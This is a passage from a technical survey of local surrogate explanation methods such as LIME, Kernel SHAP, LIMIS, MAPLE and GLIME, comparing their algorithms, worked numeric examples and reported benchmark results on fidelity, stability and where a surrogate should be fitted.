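Each point is either in or out of the selection, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the network through this step. LIMIS instead uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. It multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the selection and moves the network's parameters in the direction opposite to the product. Over many random selections, the ones with low losses become more likely. In the 2019 version, Yoon and colleagues made training more stable by subtracting the loss of one simple model fitted to all the data. The 2022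 version omits this subtraction.

The resulting weights measure how useful each training point is to the surrogate. LIMIS can therefore select points even when the black box fits its training data exactly and the influence-weighted fit has no usable weights.

### Tests of LIMIS

Yoon and colleagues first used functions with known slopes as the black box to test whether LIMIS recovers the right coefficients. In the simplest function, the output is x₁ + 2x₂ when x₁₀ is negative and x₃ + 2x₄ otherwise. The correct surrogate has coefficients of 1 and 2 on one pair of features and zero on the rest.

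LIMIS came closer to the correct coefficients than LIME, SILO or MAPLE. LIME's coefficients were always more than 1.6 away from the correct ones. A line that averaged the two rules, with coefficients of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, would be 1.58 away in Euclidean distance, so LIME did no better than a method that ignored x₁₀. MAPLE also has difficulty here because x₁₀ determines which features matter but does not predict the output by itself, so the forest gains little by splitting on it.

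Weights that depend on the query were important in these tests. With the largest training set, a method that learned one weight per training point for all queries had an average error of 0.74, compared with 0.29 for LIMIS. Influence weights may vary too little between queries. Barshan and colleagues found that the same few outliers are often the most influential points for many queries.

*LIMIS* also reports tests on five real datasets. The table gives the R² between the surrogates' outputs and those of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, at held-out queries. The surrogates were linear for the first three datasets and small decision trees for the last two.

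| Dataset | LIME | SILO | MAPLE | LIMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog feedback | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Facebook comments | 0.22 | −0.43 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| News popularity | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Adult income | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Weather | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with three other kinds of black box, and LIMIS had the highest R² in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. Its lead over MAPLE was often small. The largest gap was on the Facebook data with LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, where LIMIS scored 0.43 and MAPLE scored −3.23, far worse than a constant prediction.

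These scores measure agreement at the query, which LIMIS is also trained to achieve. A flat line could score perfectly, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the coefficients are right. Yoon and colleagues therefore also measured errors at inputs near the query. For XGBoost on the Facebook data, the average absolute error rose from 6.39 at the query to 6.53 nearby for LIMIS, and from 7.66 to 8.19 for MAPLE. The small increase is encouraging, but boosted trees often give the same output over short distances, and in those cases a flat line would also do well.

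The surrogates sometimes predicted the true outcomes better than the black box did. On the news data, a random forest had an average absolute error of 3,378, while its LIMIS surrogates had an error of 2,396. The lower error reflects low fidelity to the forest, which the surrogates are meant to imitate, since the R² between the two was only 0.65.

Training LIMIS on about 600,000 Facebook records took just under five hours on one graphics processor. Each explanation then took less than 10 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for LIME. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the weight network is itself a black box, so users can see which training points it selected but not why.

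### ILIME: influence on the surrogate

*ILIME* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019) describes a method based on the instances that most influence the prediction to be explained. These could be the training points that influence the black box, and the paper's name and summary suggest a method very close to the influence-weighted fit. However, later papers describe ILIME differently.

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) describes ILIME as using influence functions to give more weight to the neighbours that matter most in the surrogate's linear fit. In LIME and its variants, these neighbours are artificial inputs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists ILIME as changing how LIME fits the surrogate but not how it generates samples. ILIME therefore probably measures the influence of these artificial inputs on the surrogate, not that of training points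 on the black box.

The two kinds of influence can differ completely. Suppose the black box is x², the query is at x = 1, and the perturbed inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights, the surrogate is 3x − 1, which gives 2 at the query. Omitting the input at 0 changes this value by −1.33, while omitting the input at the query changes it by only +0.43. These numbers would be the same for any training data that produced this black box.

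Weighting the four inputs by the size of these effects gives a slope of 2.72, compared with 3 for equal weights and a correct slope of 2. The improvement is partly luck, because the largest weight goes to the input at 0, whose output the original line fits no better than the other three.

ElShawi and colleagues report that ILIME approximates black-box models more accurately than LIME and gives better explanations. If the later descriptions are right, this result is not evidence for or against using training-point influence to choose a neighbourhood.

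LIME is also a fairly weak baseline. Gaudel and colleagues improved on it just by drawing perturbed inputs closer to the query. When they explained a logistic regression trained on the Compas dataset, their method found all of the model's most important features, while LIME found 52% on average. A method that uses training points might therefore beat LIME because of a better neighbourhood size. Knab and colleagues report that many papers on LIME variants compare their method only with the original LIME, and that about half of the variants they reviewed have no public code.

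### SLISE and the dual method

SLISE, introduced in 2019, uses robust regression, which fits a linear model to part of the data and ignores the rest. To explain a prediction, it looks for a linear model that passes through the black box's output at the query and comes within a chosen tolerance of as many other outputs as possible. SLISE selects points only by this fit, so they need not be close to the query or have any influence on the black box.

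For example, suppose SLISE explains x² at x = 1, using the outputs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 0.9. A line through (1, 1) can come within 0.9 of the outputs at both 2 and 3, but not of those at both 0 and 2. SLISE therefore keeps the point at 3 and drops the point at 0, although 0 is closer to the query. The best line for the points it keeps has a slope of 3.8, almost twice the correct slope of 2.

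The dual method, which Andrei Konstantinov and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a single fit to compute both feature coefficients and scores for training points. It generates new inputs by mixing training points around the query in random proportions. It then runs the black box on these mixtures and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the proportions. The coefficients of this model are the training points' scores, and a matrix calculation converts them into feature coefficients.

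If the black box is x², the training points are at 0 and 2, and the mixtures are spread evenly between them, the scores are −0.67 and 3.33. These are the surrogate's values at the two points. Dividing their difference by the distance of 2 gives a slope of 2, which is correct for a query at x = 1. The mixtures fill the gap between the training points, which the influence-weighted fit cannot do. However, the scores do not estimate what would happen if either point were missing from the training data. The slope depends on which neighbours the method chooses, since points at 0 and 3 would give a slope of 3.

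### Deleting the points that MAPLE ranks highly

MAPLE's weights are an appealing substitute for influence because they take much less time to compute for each prediction. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, measured how long different methods take to score every training point for one prediction of a boosted-tree model. On the Adult income dataset, a version of influence functions for boosted trees took about 1,500 seconds, while MAPLE took 0.06 seconds after about three hours of preparation.

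Brophy and Lowd also tested whether the points that MAPLE ranks highly matter to the model. For 50 randomly chosen test points, each method scored the training points, and they combined the scores into one ranking. They then deleted the training data in steps of 10%, starting with the points ranked as most helpful to the predictions, and retrained the model after each step. If a ranking is good, performance should drop sharply in the early steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

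TREX adapts representer points to tree ensembles, and the paper introducing it compares it with MAPLE. TREX uses the leaves that two points reach, and the values in those leaves, to measure how similar the points are. It then trains a kernel model to imitate the ensemble and takes the training points' scores from that model.

Deleting the points that TREX ranked highest generally caused the earliest and largest drops. Deleting points by MAPLE's ranking was usually less effective, although it caused a large drop on the Adult data once most of the training set was gone. The models stayed relatively accurate even after the random deletion of 90% of the data.

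One likely reason for MAPLE's weaker results is that its weights are never negative, so they can't separate training points that push a prediction up from those that push it down, as TREX can. The weights also take no account of a training point's own label, so two training points with identical features and opposite labels always get the same weight, even if removing one would raise the prediction and removing the other would lower it.

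The experiment is a limited test of leave-one-out influence because it deleted at least a tenth of the data at a time and combined the scores for 50 queries. It therefore measured how removing large groups of points affected overall performance. Influence functions were too slow to include, so we cannot tell whether they would have done better than MAPLE.

Brophy and Lowd also tested whether the methods could find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the training labels and checked the points in the order each method ranked them. MAPLE often did worse than a random order. This was a poor test of MAPLE's weights for individual queries, because its ranking depended on how many similar points surrounded each training point, which does not indicate whether that point's label is wrong.

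MAPLE's fidelity results and its deletion results are compatible. A training point can be a good place to observe the black box even if training without it would produce the same black box, as can happen in a dense cluster of similar points. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that a method's weights measure influence. Similarly, TREX's success in the deletion test does not show that a linear model fitted to its top-ranked points would describe the black box well near the query.

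## LIME and Kernel SHAP: linear models fitted to perturbed inputs

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit their linear models to artificial inputs made by changing or masking features of the query point, so the fit doesn't require training points close to the query. The variables in both linear models usually record whether a feature is present or absent. Their coefficients are therefore often not slopes with respect to the original feature values.

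### LIME's algorithm

A black box may use inputs that mean little to people, such as long vectors of numbers that represent words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the query with interpretable features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). In a text, each feature is a word. In an image, it is a super-pixel, which is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then works as follows:

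1. Choose at random how many of the query's features to keep, and then which ones. The result is a vector z′ of ones and zeros.
2. Turn z′ into an input z that the black box can use, by deleting the absent words or greying out the absent super-pixels.
3. Run the black box to get f(z).
4. Give the sample the weight exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width.
5. After many such samples, choose K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model to those K features by weighted least squares.

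With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

The interpretable features limit what LIME can explain. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of super-pixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

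Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.8 for "not bad", 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.5 for an empty review. Adding "not" to "bad" raises the output by 0.7, but adding it to an empty review lowers the output by 0.1. LIME's coefficient for "not" is a weighted average of these two effects. If the fit uses each of the four versions once and divides a version's weight by four for each word removed, the coefficient is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. The coefficient for "bad" is 0.24.

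### The default for tabular data

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a picture of a curved decision boundary. Samples surround the query, those nearest to it get the most weight, and a straight line follows the boundary nearby. On tables of numbers, LIME's software works quite differently from this picture. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse the software's default settings mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

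| Step | Text and images in the paper | Default for tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | A word or super-pixel is present | A feature's value is in the same quarter of the data as the query's |
| Sampling | Remove parts of the query | Pick one of the four bins at random for each feature, then a value within it |
| Distance | Between the sample and the query | Based on the number of features in a different bin |
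| Fit | Lasso, then least squares | Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero |

If k of the d features are in a different bin from the query's, the sample's weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), with ν = √(0.75d). These weights do little to make the fit local, because even a sample outside the query's bin for every feature has a weight of exp(−2/3) = 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample in all the query's bins. LIME's documentation gives a slightly smaller width, 0.75√d, which lowers the minimum only to 0.41.

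With a wide kernel and many samples, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient for feature j approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j is in the query's bin − overall average output),

where p is the number of bins. This is the same as the average output in the query's bin minus the average output in the other bins.

The coefficient can have the opposite sign to the slope. Suppose the black box is x², the bins are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and the samples are spread evenly within each bin. For a query at x = 1.5, the average output is 2.33 in its own bin and 6.33 across the others, so the coefficient is −4, even though the slope at that point is 3. The coefficient correctly describes the effect of x being between 1 and 2 rather than in another bin, but a reader who takes it for a slope will expect the output to fall as x rises.

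All queries in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two almost identical queries on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get very different explanations.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise, and that for a linear model each coefficient is proportional to the model's own. But the constant of proportionality can be zero. If the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the query is just above 0, the constant is 3.33 with four bins. With five bins it is zero, because the query is in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the other four. In a test with ten features, changing from four bins to five shrank all ten coefficients almost to zero.

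The kernel width can matter just as much. For a kernel model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient in the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width, which avoids the range where the coefficients are erratic but makes the explanation less local.

If users turn off the bins, the software draws each continuous feature from a normal distribution centered on its average in the data. To center the distribution on the query instead, which is closer to the picture in the original paper, users must also turn on `sample_around_instance`.

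### What Gaussian samples around the query estimate

If the samples come from a normal distribution centred on the query, the coefficients have a simple meaning. Suppose there is one feature, each sample z has mean x₀ and standard deviation σ, and the fit uses no further weights or penalty. With many samples, the least-squares slope approaches the covariance of z and f(z) divided by σ². Integration by parts shows that this covariance is σ² times the average of f′(z), so the slope is

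b = average of f′(z) over the samples.

For f(x) = x³, the derivative is 3x². The average of z² is x₀² + σ², so at x₀ = 1 the fitted slope is 3 + 3σ². This is 3.75 when σ is 0.5 and 6 when σ is 1, while the true slope at x₀ is 3. More samples would not bring the fitted slope closer to 3, because the fit estimates the average slope over a region.

With several features, the coefficients are the average gradient. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) point out in *Glime* that this is the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. As σ shrinks to zero, this average becomes the ordinary gradient. Unlike SmoothGrad, the regression requires only the black box's outputs, not access to its gradients.

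Adding weights or a penalty changes the estimated slope even when the black box stays the same. Weighting each sample by exp(−(z − x₀)²/(2ν²)) has the same effect as sampling from a narrower distribution, with variance 1/(1/σ² + 1/ν²). For x³ with σ = ν = 1, this variance is 0.5 and the slope is 4.5. A ridge penalty of λb² added to the average squared error multiplies the slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the penalty halves the slope from 3.75 to 1.88.

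σ can be too small. Gaudel and colleagues note that for random forests, whose outputs change in steps, too local a fit gives only zeros. In the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, with the query at 0.48, the slope is 3.9 when σ is 0.1 but 0.03 when σ is 0.005, because almost no samples fall beyond the jump.

### Shapley values

SHAP explains a prediction by dividing the difference between it and a baseline output among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the players are the M features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

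φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins, taken over every order in which the features could join.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider explanations that add up one number for each feature that is present. They prove that Shapley values are the only such explanation with three properties:

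- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the baseline output add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, its contribution does not fall.

This result takes v as given, so it does not make the explanation unique in practice. Two analysts who fill in missing features differently will get different Shapley values for the same prediction.

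### Kernel SHAP's regression

Computing Shapley values directly requires the output for all 2^M sets of features. Kernel SHAP instead gets them from a regression, which makes it possible to use a sample of the sets. It finds the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M that minimise

Σ w(S) (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)²,

where the inner sum covers the features in S and the weights are

w(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)].

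C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The regression has the same form as a datamodel, with features in place of training points.

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the baseline output and the prediction exactly. *shapr* (2025) credits this regression to Charnes and colleagues (1988) and describes replacing the infinite weights with a large constant, such as a million.

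Comparing two features, i and j, shows why these weights give Shapley values. At the minimum, the difference φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all sets T that contain neither feature. There are C(M − 2, |T|) such sets of each size, and multiplying this number by the weight w for a set of |T| + 1 features always gives 1/M. Every size therefore counts equally in the average, as it does in the difference between two Shapley values. Since the differences and the total are both correct, and together they determine each φᵢ, the fitted values are the Shapley values.

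The Shapley kernel gives high weights to very small and very large sets. With 15 features, a set of one or 14 features has about 1,700 times the weight of a set of seven. LIME's kernel gives high weights only to samples close to the complete input. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weights also lead to recognisable coefficients, but those coefficients are not Shapley values.

For the review "not bad", the Shapley values are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The table compares the two surrogates with the classifier.

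| Words kept | Classifier | LIME's surrogate | Kernel SHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Kernel SHAP is exact for the full and empty reviews but wrong by 0.4 when one word is missing. Removing "bad" from the full review lowers the output by 0.4, but adding "bad" to an empty review also lowers it by 0.4, so the two effects cancel and the word's Shapley value is zero. LIME is more accurate close to the full review but gives a negative probability for the empty one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that the choice between these kernels strongly affects how an explanation divides non-linear effects among features.

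With many features, Kernel SHAP's results are estimates. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the proof of exactness requires every possible set of features. According to SHAP's documentation, Kernel SHAP uses 2M + 2,048 samples by default for M features. With 15 features, that is 2,078 samples, compared with 32,768 possible sets. Since version 0.47.0, it selects only ten features by default, so in a model with more features, a value of zero may mean only that the feature was not selected.

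### Contributions are not slopes

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, whereas a slope measures the effect of changing the feature a little. For f = x₁x₂ at the query (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 6 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature adds 6 if it is included second and nothing if it is included first. Averaging over the two orders gives both features a Shapley value of 3, while the gradient at the query is (3, 2).

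The match for the first feature is a coincidence. Raising x₂ by one unit raises the output by 2, not 3. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives 1.5 and 1, which doesn't match the gradient either.

The contributions also depend on the baseline, while the gradient does not:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | SHAP for x₁ | SHAP for x₂ | Gradient at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
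| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (3, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (3, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | (3, 2) |

In the last row, x₁ gets no credit because its value equals the baseline's, although the output is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂.

In Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a linear loan model has a coefficient of 0.01 for income in thousands, and the average income is 50. For an applicant with an income of 40, income contributes −0.10, which means it lowers the prediction by 0.10 compared with an average income. A higher income would still raise the prediction, because the coefficient is positive.

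SHAP's documentation correctly describes the values as coefficients from a local linear regression. The variables in that regression are ones and zeros that record which features are present, so each feature's coefficient is the effect of changing that feature from its baseline value to its value in the query, averaged over the possible states of the other features.

### Filling in missing features

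The value of v(S) depends on how the analyst fills in the missing features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common choices:

- **Single reference:** use fixed values, such as zeros or averages.
- **Marginal:** average the output over values of the missing features drawn from data, ignoring the values of the known features.
- **Conditional:** average the output over values that the missing features would be likely to take, given the known ones.

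Replacing a feature with its average can give a different result from averaging the model's output over the background data. Suppose the model is x², the query is x = 1, and the background data contain −1 and 1. The average value of x is 0, where the output is 0, so x contributes 1 − 0 = 1. But the average output is 1, so by the marginal method x contributes 1 − 1 = 0. Kernel SHAP's software uses the marginal method by default, with user-supplied background data. For larger problems, its documentation suggests summarising the background data with clusters or using a single reference value, which saves time but can change the answer in this way.

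Marginal and conditional values differ when features are correlated. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The query is (1, 1). The marginal method gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Under the conditional method, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so v({2}) = 0.8. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added then gives 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂.

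Researchers disagree about what a feature's contribution should measure. Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional method is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It also avoids running the model on impossible combinations of features. shapr's documentation likewise treats conditional values as the true Shapley values and describes Kernel SHAP as an approximation that assumes independent features. However, conditional values give credit to x₂ in the example even though changing x₂ would never change the output. They are suited to measuring how informative each feature is about the prediction, while the marginal method is better for finding which inputs the model uses.

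LIME involves the same kind of choice, but less visibly. For images, its samples depend on the colour or pattern that replaces a missing super-pixel. For tabular data, it samples each feature separately, so it does not reproduce even strong correlations between features in the training data.

### LIME's instability and GLIME

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can give different explanations because its samples are random. Tan and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photographs by running LIME with ten random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-scoring super-pixels from each run. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of super-pixels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With a kernel width of 0.25 and over 2,000 samples, the average index was about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 super-pixels.

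Tan and colleagues trace the problem to very small weights. In the kernel they use, a sample with k masked super-pixels has a weight of exp(−k/σ²). With 20 super-pixels and σ = 0.25, a typical sample has ten masked and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample with just one masked has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, but only about one random sample in 50,000 has at most one masked. The squared errors therefore add almost nothing to the fitting objective, and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. Small differences between samples then determine the ranking. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so its surrogate predicted little better than a constant.

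Removing the weights made LIME more stable at these widths. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because when nearly all the weights are close to zero, there are effectively too few samples to determine the coefficients.

Gaudel and colleagues found a similar collapse on tabular data. They used LIME without bins to explain a random forest trained on the wine dataset, and at a kernel width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. Nearly all the weight was on the query itself, and slopes can't be estimated from a single point.

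Tan and colleagues' GLIME framework builds locality into the sampling instead of the weights. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each super-pixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and gives every sample the same weight. It converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, but it was stable with only 200 to 400 samples. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the query. It was similarly stable and doesn't need a replacement colour for missing super-pixels.

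GLIME-Binomial also has a better theoretical guarantee. The number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of super-pixels for LIME, but only as the fifth power of the number of super-pixels for GLIME-Binomial. These are upper bounds on the samples needed, so LIME may need fewer.

There is reason for caution about the results at a width of 0.25, because GLIME-Binomial's formula gives each super-pixel only about a one-in-nine-million chance of being masked at that width. Almost every sample would then be the unchanged photograph, and an explanation can be stable without containing any information. At a width of 1, the chance is 27%, so the comparison there is more meaningful.

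Second, LIME's documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images. With that distance in the original paper's kernel, a sample with half its super-pixels masked has a weight of about 0.25, not 10⁻⁷⁰. Tiny weights are a convincing explanation for instability with the kernel that Tan and colleagues analyse, but they may not explain instability under the software's default settings.

Drawing more samples can make LIME's explanations more consistent across runs without making them local. On ImageNet, the distance between LIME's samples and the original photograph was typically about 0.7 times the norm of the photograph's pixel vector. GLIME-Gauss can sample much closer. Its fidelity was highest over neighbourhoods with a radius somewhat larger than σ, so users who care about a particular radius may want to choose a σ somewhat smaller than that radius.

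### Credit for suppressor features

An explanation can be stable and faithful to the model but still mislead people about the data. A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical relationship with the target but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give an example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model should predict and d is independent noise. The model x₁ − x₂, with coefficients 1 and −1, recovers s exactly. Someone who reads these coefficients as evidence about the signal would conclude that x₂ is as informative as x₁, although x₂ contains only noise.

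Gjølbye and colleagues show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all assign substantial importance to a suppressor in a non-linear version of this problem. PatternLocal, which they propose, starts with the coefficients from one of these methods. It calculates the surrogate's output at training points, weighted by closeness to the query, and regresses each feature on that output. In the linear example, the surrogate's output is s. Across the whole dataset, x₁ varies with s but x₂ doesn't, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

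Calling the original coefficients false positives makes sense only if the goal is to find features related to the target. The model uses x₂, and raising x₂ by one unit lowers the output by one, so the correct coefficient in a local linear explanation is −1, not PatternLocal's zero.

PatternLocal's correction also weakens as the neighbourhood shrinks. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the suppressor gets a score of zero, but their proof uses correlations from the whole dataset, and a narrow kernel removes most of the correlation between features. In the linear example, if s and d both have a standard normal distribution, a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1 gives x₂ a score half the size of x₁'s. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises this to 80%.

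Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial 64 × 64 images in which small block shapes determined the class. Smoothing the background noise turned some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes much better than other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But in the test that combined moving shapes with smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Those filters don't use the model, so a method can score well on this benchmark by finding the relevant object without describing how the model responds to its inputs.

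## Where the surrogate should be fitted

The obvious place to fit a local surrogate is around the query point. For classifiers, some researchers instead fit it around the nearest part of the decision boundary, and others fit it only to real records that resemble the query. The coefficients can differ greatly between these choices because each surrogate approximates the model on different points.

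### Three answers for one prediction

Suppose a classifier's output is

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 1))).

The model's decision boundary is at x = 1, where its output f(x) is 0.5. The query is at x = 0, where the output is about 0.00005. The slope at any input is 10 × f(x) × (1 − f(x)), which is 0.00045 at the query and 2.5 at the boundary. If the nearby training inputs are −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a line fitted with equal weights to the model's outputs at those inputs has a slope of 0.09.

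| Where the line fits | Slope | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Around the query, x = 0 | 0.00045 | How does the output respond to a small change in this input? |
| Around the boundary, x = 1 | 2.5 | How does the output change where the classification switches? |
| Real data near the query | 0.09 | How does the output vary among real cases like this one? |

The slope at the query correctly shows that a small change in x has almost no effect, but it is little help to someone who wants a different classification. The slope at the boundary shows that x matters there, but it can't be used at the query because it would predict a rise of 2.5 between x = 0 and x = 1, where the true rise is 0.5. The slope on the training data comes almost entirely from the point at 0.8 and would be much smaller without it.

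With one feature, the choice of where to fit the surrogate can change only the size of the slope. The log-odds of this model are 10x − 10, so fitting to them would give a slope of 10 everywhere. With several features and a curved boundary, the relative importance of the features can change too, even on the log-odds scale. Suppose the log-odds are x₂ − x₁² and the query is (3, 0). The gradient there is (−6, 1), so x₁ has six times the effect of x₂. The nearest point on the boundary is (1, 1), where the gradient is (−2, 1) and x₁ has twice the effect of x₂.

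Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. A customer refused credit may want to know what distinguishes them from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction for a census record. Both explanations may be correct, but the methods give users no way to choose between them.

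### Sampling around the nearest boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a surrogate for a classifier should describe the part of the decision boundary closest to the query, because features with a global influence can hide features that matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, a split near the root affects many more predictions than a split near the leaves.

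Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by their income if they are 25 or older and by their savings if they are under 25. For an applicant aged 22, the correct coefficients are 0 for income and 1 for savings. But if applicants under 25 have 10% of the weight in the fit, and age, income and savings are independent, least squares gives coefficients of 0.9 for income and 0.1 for savings.

LIME is vulnerable to this problem because its default samples come from the whole range of the data. Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions for three queries in different places. The three surrogates had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each query.

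Their alternative, Local Surrogate, works as follows:

1. Generate inputs in larger and larger spheres around the query until the black box assigns one of them to a different class. This is the border point.
2. Draw new inputs evenly from a sphere of fixed radius around the border point.
3. Run the black box on these inputs and fit the surrogate to its outputs.

Centring the sphere on the border point ensures that the sample contains both classes. A sphere around a query deep inside one class might contain only that class.

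The comparison of this method with LIME used random forests and scored each surrogate by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The test inputs came from a sphere around the query, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest data point.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a tuned, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
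|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing LIME's kernel gave nearly all of the improvement on the crescents but helped little or not at all on the other datasets. This supports the argument that the problem is where LIME samples, not just how it weights the samples.

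AUC measures how well a surrogate separates the classes, which is what Local Surrogate aims to do, but not whether the coefficients match the model's slopes at the query. It is also undefined if all the test inputs are in one class, which can happen because, as Laugel and colleagues acknowledge, a test sphere can be too small to reach the boundary. Local Surrogate's choice of the nearest boundary point depends on the units of the features, and Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that describing the boundary may take several points in different directions. The method also does not apply directly to regression models, because they have no decision boundary.

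### LEAFAGE: training points near the boundary

A sphere of fixed radius can still be too large or too small. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) instead bases the size of the neighbourhood on the data. It finds the training point nearest the query that the black box assigns to the other class. It then takes the training points closest to that point, with the same number from each predicted class, and fits a linear classifier to the black box's labels for them. The number per class is a small multiple (ten in the paper's tests) of the number of features.

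This makes the region smaller where data are dense, but it doesn't guarantee a local fit. For example, the standard wine dataset has 13 features, so the rule would require 130 training points per class, but the whole training set contains only about 125 of the 178 records.

Adhikari and colleagues compared LEAFAGE with LIME on six kinds of classifier and six two-class problems. LIME was significantly better in 11 of the 18 combinations with a linear classifier, as expected, because one linear surrogate is right everywhere for those models and LIME fits it to many more points. With non-linear classifiers, LEAFAGE was better in 5 of 18. For a random forest on artificial data with heavily overlapping classes, LEAFAGE had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for LIME. These results suggest that training points near the boundary can help with non-linear models, but far from consistently.

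They also tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. The 86 participants who passed attention checks saw a model classify houses as high or low in value, then predicted its output for similar houses. Those who saw feature importances scored 7.2 on average, significantly below the 8.4 of those who saw no explanation. Those who saw similar houses from the training data scored 8.8, which was not significantly different from the score with no explanation.

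The result doesn't show that slopes are unhelpful, because LEAFAGE's importance score is the absolute value of a feature's coefficient times its value. The score doesn't indicate whether a larger feature value would raise or lower the prediction, and some participants said it was hard to tell what change in a feature would alter the outcome.

An influence-weighted fit may also give more weight to points near the boundary. With logistic loss, influence is proportional to the residual, and correctly classified points have their largest residuals near the boundary. In the sigmoid example, if the training points at 0 and 0.8 both have the label 0, the residual at 0.8 is about 2,600 times as large as the one at 0. Unless the target sensitivities offset this, the fit will mostly describe the model near 0.8, not near the query at 0.

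### ABLE: pairs of points on either side

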